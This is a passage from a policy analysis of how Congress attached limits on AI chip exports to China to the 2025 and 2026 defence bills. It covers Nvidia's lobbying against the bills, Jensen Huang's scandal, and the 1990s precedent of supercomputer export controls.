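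Khawam doubts that Congress should have gone so far. He does not object to leaving out the emergency power, because he sees no plausible emergency in which the United States would need to rush advanced chips to China. But he worries that a ban reflects an assessment of the threat at one moment and may remain long after that assessment has changed, because Congress rarely repeals laws. He would prefer notice for all the chips, informal holds and no emergency waiver, which would let a president quietly withdraw a sale after hearing that Congress objected.

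Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US official who worked on AI policy, argues that no policy of selling AI chips to China can be permissive, enforceable and safe at once, and that the only sensible course is to sell none. If he is right, the flexibility that Khawam values is the problem, because each exception would rely on safeguards that BIS cannot enforce.

The disagreement depends partly on what one expects of the executive branch. Khawam's version works only if the administration treats objections from Congress as legitimate, and he concedes that the bill's drafters probably could not assume this. For the next few years, at least, that seems a good reason to prefer the ban. In the longer run his concern is sound, and the two-year lock is a reasonable compromise because it protects the limits from the administration that wants to relax them and lets later officials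 adjust them without a new law.

A ban would also leave the executive branch considerable discretion. BIS would still decide which chips meet the thresholds, investigate smuggling and bring cases. An administration can neglect a statute as it can a rule, though neglecting a statute is harder to defend in public. Because people close to the president objected to the bill, its supporters looked for a larger bill to carry it. By July 2026 they expected to include it in the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Sen. Banks, 2026).

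## Export limits in the annual defence bill

The annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, sets American military policy and authorises the Pentagon's spending. Congress has passed it 65 years in a row (Wilson, 2025, *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*). A standalone chip bill needs floor time from party leaders in both chambers, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and a president willing to sign it. If it is attached to the defence bill, it becomes law when the defence bill does. Congress has done most of its successful AI lawmaking since late 2022 this way (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). The bill for fiscal 2026 alone contained nearly two dozen AI provisions (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*).

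### Who decides what stays in

Each chamber normally passes its own version first. The leaders of the two armed services committees and of both parties then negotiate a single text in private, and each chamber votes on it, usually with no chance to amend it. By custom, the negotiators also seek the agreement of any other committee chair whose subject a provision touches. For chip exports, that means the chairs of House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking. A chair who refuses can keep a provision out without a vote or a public explanation, much as a senior committee member can hold up an arms sale. A chip limit can therefore fail even though the defence bill is sure to pass.

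The president has less room to refuse export limits in the defence bill than in a bill on chips alone. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Marketplace in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wants more defence spending and money for the war with Iran. This slightly overstates the pressure on him, since the bill only authorises spending and Congress provides the money separately. Trump also vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a legal protection for internet companies. Congress overrode him nine days later, with only 13 senators voting to sustain the veto. He could veto the bill over chips, but Congress would probably override him again.

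The White House therefore has its best chance of removing a provision during the private negotiation, when it can ask leaders to drop it before the bill reaches the president. Eastland wrote for Bloomberg in December 2026 that administrations typically lobby for final changes at this stage. The White House got what it wanted on chips at the same stage in 2025.

### The GAIN AI Act, 2025

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, would have given American buyers priority in buying advanced AI chips. A chipmaker could not have exported them to China or another "country of concern" while customers in the United States were waiting for them or wanted to buy them. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the bill in the Senate, and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, backed it. Briefly's *AI export control bill passes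 Senate as NDAA amendment* collects remarks from supporters, who presented the bill as an America-first measure that would stop small businesses and startups from having to wait behind China's technology giants.

The bill's priority rule would have worked almost like a ban while American demand exceeded supply, as it did for the best chips. If supply had caught up, the bill would not have stopped Nvidia from selling to China, whatever the buyer meant to do with the chips. BIS would still have had to judge the military risk under its own rules.

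The Senate passed its defence bill, which included the GAIN AI Act, on 9 October 2025 by 77 votes to 20. Senators were voting on the whole bill, so the margin is weak evidence of how many would have defended the chip provision against the president.

Nvidia led the lobbying to remove the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill, with the White House's support, according to Eastland. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump and visited the Capitol, where he told reporters that the act was detrimental to the United States. The negotiators left the act out of their final text. They released that text on 7 December, a few days late, according to the Washington Examiner's *NDAA text neglects IVF expansion and housing but includes China restrictions* (2025).

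Trump announced the H200 sales to China the next day. *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article in The Business Times, puts the clearance "weeks later", which fits the January BIS rule but not the president's decision. The one-day gap suggests that the White House was protecting a policy it had nearly settled. If the GAIN AI Act had become law, Nvidia could have shipped H200s to China only after satisfying its American customers, and Trump would have had less to offer Beijing.

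But the negotiators also left out a limit on state AI laws that Trump had publicly demanded, so they were not simply following White House instructions. Perhaps they were dropping contested AI provisions so that the bill could pass on time, and would have dropped the chip limit even if the White House had opposed it less firmly.

Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, expected the GAIN AI Act to fail and had already introduced the SAFE Chips Act in the Senate on 4 December. For 30 months it would have required BIS to refuse licences to buyers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea for any chip more capable than those they could already obtain. This would have blocked the H200 sales that Trump announced four days after the bill was introduced. The defence bill that Trump signed on 18 December did not include the SAFE Chips Act. Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH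 Act the same day.

Banks did not regard the GAIN AI Act as a complete loss. His office says, in a release reprinted as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), that the administration put the Act's core principles into the H200 rule of January 2026. The claim has some merit because the rule requires a certificate on American customers' waiting times. But the certificate is weaker than a statute because BIS can drop the requirement and the exporter judges its own backlog.

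### Three bills and a stalled Senate

Banks and his colleagues next introduced a Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act on 30 April 2026, and it went to the Banking Committee, according to the U.S. Congress record. By then the House Foreign Affairs Committee had also voted 42 to 0 to approve the Chip Security Act, which concerns tracking exported chips. A third bill, the MATCH Act, would press allied countries to stop selling chipmaking machines to China.

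In July Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, put all three into his manager's amendment, a package of agreed changes that the committee's leaders offer together. The White House had not yet publicly stated a position, according to a news report that Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) republished. Much of the technology industry opposed all three.

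The package then stalled when a Senate vote to begin debate on the defence bill failed on 14 July, the day Banks announced that his bill had been included. The vote was 50 to 46, ten short of the 60 votes needed. Democrats voted against it because of the Iran war and the size of the budget. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, with only six Democrats in favour, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reported that the House version had no comparable chip limits.

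Beijing and the technology industry used the delay to object. Beijing denounced the measures within days of their inclusion in the bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In September the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, asked congressional leaders to keep the Chip Security Act out. It argued that even the impression of growing government control over American products would make foreign customers trust them less.

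Later that month the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, came to Washington on a state visit, and Senate Democrats held a news conference to demand votes on the chip bills. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) pointed out that Republicans had already agreed to include them in the defence bill, and that it could not move until after the elections. The Democrats' own vote in July had helped to delay it. Attaching chip limits to the defence bill can get them past a president who opposes them, but it also means that other disputes over defence can hold them up.

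### Huang's resignation and return

On 29 October, five days before the midterm elections, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and major Nvidia customer, was already under investigation over diversion. China denies that the woman is a spy, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). Huang told House members that he did not believe she was an intelligence asset or that he had shared sensitive information, International Business Times UK's *'Potentially Telling'* reported.

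According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Huang acknowledged an affair on 8 November, and Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation. He resigned on 12 November as the board reportedly prepared to remove him, and Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value over the next few days. On 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back, but Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to reinstate him, and they did so on 23 November.

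Trump's intervention turned a personal scandal into a question about his judgement. The same day, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer cited the reinstatement as a reason for Congress to act on chip exports. Republicans who had kept quiet about the H200 a year earlier also began to speak up. The Business Times reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus for restrictions and that Senate majority leader John Thune called new limits highly probable.

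Members of two House committees questioned Huang in private for nearly 12 hours on 1 December. He said that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them, but he accepted that some chips had reached China, according to Gregory Meeks. Four lawmakers interviewed Nvidia's top lawyer the next day. On 3 December Huang testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee.

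At that hearing, Huang said the highest-end chips should go to American companies. Banks asked why, in that case, Nvidia had fought the GAIN AI Act. Huang answered that he did not know its details and did not recall calling it detrimental.

### The agreement of 3 December

Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed shortly before he opened the hearing to include the three bills in the final defence package. Eastland reported that House and Senate leaders had already approved them, so the negotiators needed only his consent. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, described this as the first time Scott had signalled support.

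The negotiators had not released the text by 5 December. Public knowledge of its contents comes from anonymous sources who described private talks to Eastland. They said that the bills had changed little, and two of the changes they described make the limits less burdensome.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern. H200s would still need a licence for each sale. According to a July summary from Banks's office, Commerce would first have to give Congress certifications much like those in Mast's bill, covering American supply, scarce factory capacity, existing controls on users and uses, and remote access by unauthorised parties. The summary did not mention a congressional vote to block a licence, which was the main feature of Mast's original bill. If the negotiators dropped the vote, they also removed much of what Sacks had objected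 to in January, and Congress would be left with the certifications and the ban on Blackwell-class chips.

The final version also contains language, supported by the Pennsylvania Republican Dave McCormick, aimed at Chinese firms that rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. Clear authority from Congress would answer WilmerHale's doubts about the legal basis of BIS's November rule, though how fully will depend on the wording.

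The version of the Chip Security Act that the House committee passed in March would give Commerce a year to require a tracking mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, quotes the text in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* and notes that location checks are only one of several permitted mechanisms, alongside "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. Rehman's objection to the audits is sensible, because a smuggler with advance warning can move the chips back for the day. Eastland's account of the final bill, which refers to location tracking or inventory monitoring, suggests that Commerce will keep this choice, so an administration that wants light enforcement could choose the lightest option.

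Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use Nvidia software that can report where its processors are. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported that the company was by then open to supporting limits on exports to American adversaries. If Commerce accepts the software as a tracking mechanism, the law will require Nvidia to do little beyond what it has already offered.

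The MATCH Act would put more pressure on other countries. Ricketts introduced it with Schumer, Jim Risch, an Idaho Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat. American officials would first negotiate with allies that make chip-manufacturing equipment, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan. Those governments would have 150 days to match American controls, according to UA.News' *Прем’єр Нідерландів назвав законопроєкт США про чипи вкрай необачним*, a Ukrainian summary of Politico's reporting. If they did not, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies. The summary also says that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill highly imprudent and unnecessary, and planned to write to Congress. ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print circuits onto silicon, expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

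Opponents of the MATCH Act won a concession on maintenance. An earlier version would have barred ASML's staff from maintaining restricted machines already in China, but the final version allows this with American permission. The Dutch government, equipment makers and American trade groups had all pushed against the bill, and it is not publicly known whose objection led to the change.

The package still has to pass both chambers, and some supporters of its chip limits dislike other parts of it. Warren backs all three bills, but she is also one of twelve senators who want the negotiators to remove provisions on defence cooperation with Israel, as Yeni Safak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* reported on 5 December.

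### How long the Blackwell ban would last

Accounts of the Blackwell ban differ partly because the text kept changing.

| Version | Length of the ban | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House committee, January 2026 | No end date, but BIS may change the thresholds two years after the administration submits a strategy | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| Senate amendment, July 2026 | 18 months, cut from two years | Senator Jim Banks's office |
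| Revised language, November 2026 | Permanent, and also covers remote access | Lau and colleagues |
| Agreed package, 3 December 2026 | At least 18 months | Eastland |

These descriptions may both be right. In the House text, two years was only the time before officials could loosen the ban. If the final bill works the same way, one reporter could call the ban permanent and another could say it lasts at least 18 months. Eastland's "at least" suggests this reading, but it could also describe a ban that lapses unless Congress renews it.

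If the ban lapses, a future administration could return to licensing Blackwells without having to lift the ban. If it stays in force until officials change it, they would have to do so openly and, under the House text, win a majority on the interagency Operating Committee.

Cutting the period from two years to 18 months would give Trump more time in office after the restriction ends. If he signs the bill in late December 2026 and the period runs from that date, it would end in June 2028, about seven months before he leaves office. A two-year period would have left him less than a month. If the period starts only with the administration's strategy, as in the House text, any delay in producing the strategy would extend the restriction. By mid-2028 a president could argue, as Trump did for the H200, that Blackwells are no longer America's best chips, since Nvidia already sells a more advanced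 line, Vera Rubin.

### Why the 2026 limits survived the negotiation

In both 2025 and 2026, senators of both parties got chip limits into the Senate's text, and Nvidia and its allies opposed them. In the closing negotiation, leaders dropped the GAIN AI Act in 2025 but kept three bills in 2026.

The H200 approvals are much of the reason the stronger bills reached the Senate's text. Mast's bill came straight after Trump's announcement. Wicker had put all three bills into his amendment by July, months before the election or the Times report, so neither of those can explain their inclusion. But the GAIN AI Act also reached the Senate's text, and passed the Senate, before it was dropped. And House leaders let their own defence bill pass without chip limits in July, when anger over the H200 was already strong.

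The contents of the 2026 bills also made them easier for Trump to accept. The GAIN AI Act would have restricted sales he was about to allow, while the AI OVERWATCH ban covers chips he has repeatedly said China should not have. Banks presented the ban as writing the president's own policy into law. That probably lowered the White House's resistance, but it can't be the full explanation, because Sacks attacked the January bill even though it also banned Blackwells.

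In November Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. They will not take control until January, so the election gave them no extra votes on this defence bill. But The Business Times argued that Republican leaders had an incentive to lock in their own terms before a Democratic Congress wrote tougher ones. Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump’s truce*, which carries The Wall Street Journal's reporting, expected Democrats to make stricter controls a priority next year if the defence bill left them out. The defeat also made it less risky for Republicans to disagree with Trump, and they first did so openly on China policy.

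The scandal is the explanation with the most direct evidence. Republican leaders tied their new statements to Nvidia, and Scott made his in the middle of the hearings. Nvidia softened its position on tracking and limits within three weeks of Huang's resignation, a year after it had fought the GAIN AI Act. Huang, the most effective opponent of chip limits in 2025, spent the critical month of 2026 defending himself. White House officials, who had helped remove the GAIN AI Act, signalled that they would support some of the new measures, Mint reported.

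Scott's case shows how hard it is to assign credit. He consented before Huang's public testimony began, so that testimony cannot have persuaded him, though the closed session two days earlier might have. On 1 December he had threatened to subpoena Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had withdrawn from a planned hearing, and about an hour later the White House confirmed that Lutnick would testify. Scott wanted him to explain the approval of H200 sales to Chinese companies, records of which the House committee had released on 19 November, at the height of the scandal. So even if the licences moved Scott, he may have been responding to facts that came to light because of Huang.

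Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, suggested to Marketplace that the outcome might be a bargain in which Trump gets Huang back at Nvidia and lawmakers get more control over chips. There is no public evidence of such a deal. Congress had no power to keep Huang out, so lawmakers had little to offer except dropping their criticism, and the hearings went ahead anyway.

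The effect of the H200 decision can be assessed separately because it came almost a year before the election and the scandal and was followed by bills and votes. The effects of the election and the scandal cannot be separated from each other. The Times report and polling day were five days apart, Johnson, Thune and Scott gave their endorsements after both, and each event gave the same Republican leaders a reason to stop protecting the White House's position.

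## Lobbying by chipmakers, cloud firms and AI developers

Nvidia kept chip limits out of the defence bill in 2025 but could not do so in 2026. American computer makers had a similar reversal in the 1990s, when the Clinton administration loosened the limits on their exports and Congress then used a defence bill to tighten them again.

### Supercomputers and the moving limit

The Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1992 the limit was 195 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a study for Congress. Chips improved so fast that any fixed limit soon covered ordinary computers, and manufacturers pressed the government to raise it. They argued that if American firms could not sell a computer, a foreign competitor would.

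The history of the limit only partly supports that argument. In the early 1990s Japan was the other major producer of supercomputers, so its companies could most easily have undercut the Americans. Yet when the United States raised the two countries' agreed limit to 2,000 MTOPS in 1993, the Japanese government protested and would go no higher than 1,500.

The manufacturers had better support from a 1995 study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense departments. It concluded that computing power was spreading too widely for MTOPS to be a good basis for control. That October, President Clinton announced a larger change, effective January 1996, that sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies needed no licence. Exports to the fourth tier, the countries listed as sponsors of terrorism, were essentially prohibited, according to Congress's audit office (GAO 1998).

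The dispute was about the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers there, or above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers. They could ship a machine between the two limits without a licence if they claimed a civilian buyer and a civilian use, according to the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*. Some computers reached military users anyway. After Washington refused to approve computers for Russian nuclear work, Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM machines by evading the licence rules and installed them at a nuclear weapons laboratory. A Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a licence to a weapons research institute run by the Chinese military.

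Congress responded in the defence bill for fiscal 1998. Clinton had twice threatened to veto it but signed it on 18 November 1997, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997). Exporters now had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The government also had to check the machines after delivery. The president could raise the threshold, but only after sending Congress a written justification and waiting six months.

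McLoughlin and Fergusson give the limits as follows. From 1996 the figures are those for the third tier.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS |
| --- | --- |
| 1992 | Licence above 195 |
| 1994 | Licence above 1,500 |
| January 1996 | Licence above 2,000 for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| November 1997 | Notice to the government above 2,000 for any buyer |
| Early 2000 | Licence above 6,500 (military) and 12,300 (civilian); notice above 6,500 |
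| August 2000 | Licence above 28,000 for any buyer; notice above 12,500 |
| January 2001 | Licence above 85,000 |
| March 2002 | Licence above 190,000 |

The 1997 law slowed the increases but did not stop them. One of its sponsors told a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives that it was meant only to let officials review certain sales, not to shut down exports. In January 2001 Clinton said he favoured ending the controls but was keeping them because the law required him to. In 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the notice rules. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, several times the level that had required notice in 1997.

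Manufacturers' lobbying and faster chips both pushed the limit up, so the record does not show how much the lobbying added. The 2002 increase closely followed the products. Intel's new Itanium chip ran at 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 of them ran at about 190,000. The Bush administration set the new limit at 190,000.

The ban on Blackwell-class chips in the 2026 defence package also depends on a performance figure, and chipmakers will probably press for a higher one as soon as officials have the power to change it. Their case is weaker than that of computer makers in the 1990s, who could point to Japanese machines of similar quality. The H200 was better than any Chinese chip when Trump was deciding whether to allow its sale, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill*.

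### Who gains from which limit

Nvidia and AMD, its main American competitor, want to sell abroad. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts in August 2025 that China could be a $50 billion market for the company, growing by 50% a year, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025).

Amazon and Microsoft, which are among Nvidia's largest customers and want the chips for their own data centres, supported the GAIN AI Act's priority for American buyers. Nvidia said the act was unnecessary because the company would never leave an American customer short. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control* found this technically true, since Chinese buyers could get only weaker chips. But if Nvidia was right, a priority rule would have added little beyond paperwork. Nvidia's opposition and Amazon and Microsoft's support suggest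 that both sides expected the rule to take chips away from Chinese buyers.

The cloud companies have less reason to support the Chip Security Act, the bill on tracking exported chips. Microsoft and OpenAI are trying to build data centres overseas, and Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* named both among the companies the bill could hurt. A company can want fewer chips sold to China and still oppose rules that make it harder to install its own chips abroad.

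Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, favours tight export limits on China. It lobbied on the GAIN AI Act in 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and on the AI OVERWATCH Act in 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). On 10 February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Senator Elizabeth Warren, who then told reporters that she and Jim Banks would introduce a bill to ban some chip sales to China, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). Anthropic sells no chips, so it loses nothing directly when Nvidia cannot sell to China, and the limits hold back Chinese developers that compete with it. Its security argument and its commercial interest both favour the limits, so it is impossible to tell from its lobbying which matters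 more to it.

Chip equipment makers have more complicated interests. American firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are barred from servicing machines in China's advanced factories, while ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan can still service them, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The American firms have complained about this unequal treatment, which the MATCH Act would reduce by pressing allies to adopt American rules. ASML has the most to lose, although it already expects China's share of its sales to fall from 29.1%, its level in 2025, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026).

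### What Nvidia has spent

Companies that lobby Congress or federal agencies must report their spending every quarter. Nvidia disclosed $90,000 for 2022, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push*, and $640,000 for 2024, according to Infobae. Its four reports for 2025 total about $4.9 million, and its first three for 2026 total $4.69 million.

The figures for the first and last quarters of 2025 come from Quiver Quantitative, which tracks lobbying filings. Nvidia (2026) reported the figure for the first quarter of 2026 in a public filing, and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) gives the figure for the second quarter.

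| Quarter | Nvidia's disclosed spending | Chip policy at the time | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–March 2025 | $940,000 | AI Diffusion Rule due to take effect in May | Quiver Quantitative |
| April–June 2025 | $620,000 | H20 sales to China blocked; Diffusion Rule dropped | Axios |
| July–September 2025 | $1.9 million | GAIN AI Act before the Senate | Axios |
| October–December 2025 | $1.44 million | GAIN AI Act dropped; H200 sales announced | Quiver Quantitative |
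| January–March 2026 | $1.29 million | AI OVERWATCH Act passes House committee | Nvidia |
| April–June 2026 | $1.25 million | Senate version introduced; MATCH Act in committee | The Next Web |
| July–September 2026 | $2.15 million | Three chip bills in the Senate's defence bill | Infobae |

In both years Nvidia spent the most on lobbying between July and September, when the Senate was considering chip limits as part of the defence bill. This timing gives some support to Banks's claim, made to Huang at the hearing on 3 December 2026, that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose the GAIN AI Act. Eastland reported the exchange in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

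However, Nvidia spent roughly $5 million on all its federal lobbying in 2025, so its disclosed spending against Banks's bill was probably well below his figure. In the second half of the year, when the fight over the GAIN AI Act was at its height, the company disclosed $3.34 million for all its lobbying. The U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the third quarter shows Nvidia lobbying under five headings, including energy, competition and defence, and does not divide the money among them. Under trade, it lists the Chip Security Act, the defence bill, a numbered amendment to that bill and the export regulations.

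Banks was closer on the number of lobbyists. CBS News counted 34 in 2025, up from four in 2022, and described them as being on Nvidia's payroll. Nvidia's reports name only five people, so most of the others presumably work for outside firms. One of these firms, The Vogel Group, began work for Nvidia in early August 2025, according to its *Lobbying Registration* (2025). A filing with the U.S. Senate shows that another took on Nvidia as a client nine days later.

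The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reports higher totals for Nvidia than the company does: $6 million for 2025 and $6.04 million for the first nine months of 2026. Infobae attributes the gap between the group's totals and the companies' own figures to accounting. Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the lobbying law's. This makes comparisons between companies inexact, but it does not explain why the group's figure for Nvidia is higher than Nvidia's own. The group may have added fees that outside firms reported separately, in which case it could have counted some money twice.

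### What the spending figures can show

Amazon and Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act and Nvidia opposed it. The act did not pass, although the two companies together spent more than five times as much on lobbying in 2025 as Nvidia did. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives totals for that year of $17.89 million for Amazon and $9.36 million for Microsoft. Both companies were also lobbying on taxes, cloud contracts and other issues, and outsiders don't know how much effort they put into the act. Nvidia also had far more at stake in it than they did.

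A year later, Nvidia spent a record amount in a single quarter, but congressional leaders still agreed to include the bills it opposed. By then, Anthropic was spending comparable amounts on the other side. It disclosed $1.6 million for the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), then $1.97 million and $2.11 million in the next two quarters, outspending Nvidia in two of the three. Anthropic also lobbied on other issues, including child safety and electricity prices.

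Two defence bills are too few to separate the effect of lobbying money from that of the scandal, the election or the president's position. Companies also spend most when they fear losing. Nvidia's record quarter for lobbying spending came after Senator Wicker had put the three bills into his package, so a simple comparison of spending and results would make lobbying look harmful to Nvidia.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter, 38% more than a year earlier. The analysis covers all AI lobbying and does not connect payments to votes or licences. Testing whether lobbying influenced either would require figures for spending on each bill, and spending that varied for reasons other than a company's fear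 of losing, but the disclosure reports provide neither.

### How the companies make their case

Most of the five lobbyists named in Nvidia's lobbying reports have worked in government. One is a former White House aide who had also worked for a Republican senator, and another was legislative director for Michael McCaul, a senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Two others worked for Democrats in Congress, and one of them later became an assistant secretary of homeland security. In the first quarter of 2026 they lobbied on the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and a bill on remote access. They contacted both chambers of Congress, the Commerce and Treasury departments and the National Security Council. In 2026 Nvidia also hired Bruce Andrews, a former Commerce Department official, as its head of external affairs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds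 Washington Influence With New PAC As AI Regulations Loom*.

The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the November 2026 rule against remote access despite industry contact with both. Nvidia seems to have had more influence at Commerce. CBS News reported that Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, was in regular contact with Secretary Howard Lutnick and with Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, and sometimes called them several times a day. A former department official said that officials there believed the contacts had shifted the agency's priority from national security to Nvidia's success. This account rests on anonymous sources, some of whom clearly disliked Teter. Nvidia replied that he is "forthright" and respectful.

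Nvidia's reports list neither Teter nor Huang as a lobbyist. That does not necessarily break any rule, because the law requires companies to name only employees who spend a substantial share of their time lobbying, but the disclosures therefore leave out the two people who probably mattered most. In Washington in December 2025, Huang met Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee, not all of whom were persuaded. John Kennedy of Louisiana said Huang's financial stake made him an unsuitable adviser on China, according to The Business Standard's *Nvidia chief courts Republicans amid debate over accelerating AI competition*. In June 2026, after declining to testify in public, Huang had a private dinner with Senate Republicans, which Warren complained about in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on Nvidia CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026).

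A trade association can present the same case as the position of a whole industry. The Semiconductor Industry Association, on whose board Teter sits, spent $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025. A former official of the association told CBS News that Nvidia had come to dominate it and had struck out a conciliatory line recognising the government's security concerns. CBS News puts spending on the whole campaign at nearly $10.5 million, but the 2025 spending it itemises for Nvidia and the association comes to less than $7 million. The Information Technology Industry Council, which has a broader membership, opposed the Chip Security Act in a letter of September 2026.

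Nvidia also attacked its opponents in public. Before the Senate voted on the GAIN AI Act, the company described the proposal as the work of "AI doomers", people who fear that AI could destroy humanity, and linked them to left-wing politics. The label was partly fair, because AI safety advocates supported the bill, but so did Amazon and Microsoft, and its author was a Republican. The attack startled the bill's Republican supporters, and the Senate still kept the proposal in its defence bill. If the campaign helped Nvidia, it probably did so among people close to the White House, whose later attacks on Mast's bill used similar themes.

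In September 2026 Nvidia and AMD asked the administration to press Congress to remove chip limits from the defence bill, an approach that had worked the year before. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*, citing Politico, reported that their main target was the AI OVERWATCH Act and that they also wanted changes to the Chip Security Act. By November the White House had moved somewhat in the opposite direction, adding language to the AI OVERWATCH Act on Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), though it had not endorsed the bills.

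### The dispute over tracking chips

The Chip Security Act has the widest range of companies against it, because its costs fall on anyone who sells or installs advanced chips abroad. Its supporters cite cases of diversion such as the Super Micro case, in which prosecutors alleged a conspiracy to send about $510 million of servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China through shell companies. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Banks and Warren told Lutnick that BIS could no longer base licences on assurances from executives with a financial stake in the outcome. If BIS could see where chips were, it would not have to rely on exporters' assurances.

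The industry raised technical and commercial objections. The technical objection, that tracking might not be feasible, weakened when Nvidia required cloud customers abroad to use its location software, Fleet Intelligence. Three days after announcing this requirement, following Huang's testimony, Nvidia was advertising the software as a new technology.

The software does not settle the technical question, because software that works for a cooperative customer may fail against a smuggler who has the machine and wants to hide it. Inspectors would still know from a missing report which chips to look for. The objection is therefore a better argument against expecting too much from tracking than against requiring it.

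The commercial objection to tracking is that foreign buyers will avoid chips that an American agency can monitor. Trade groups say tracking would discourage export deals of every kind and help Chinese suppliers. The concern has some basis, since Beijing cited security risks when it turned against the H20 in 2025, while the Chip Security Act was already before Congress. But China also had reasons to favour domestic chips and would have needed some public justification. Buyers in the Gulf or South-East Asia would be a better test, because they have fewer domestic chips to protect. The strongest companies in those markets are also American, and the rule would apply to all of them.

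### The softened servicing rule

The clearest measurable concession to industry is in the MATCH Act, the bill on chipmaking machines. Factories depend on manufacturers such as ASML to maintain and repair these machines. Without ASML's maintenance, the share of usable chips produced by Chinese factories would fall within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Chinese memory-chip makers have already stockpiled enough machines for about three years of expansion, so restricting servicing would affect them sooner than banning new sales.

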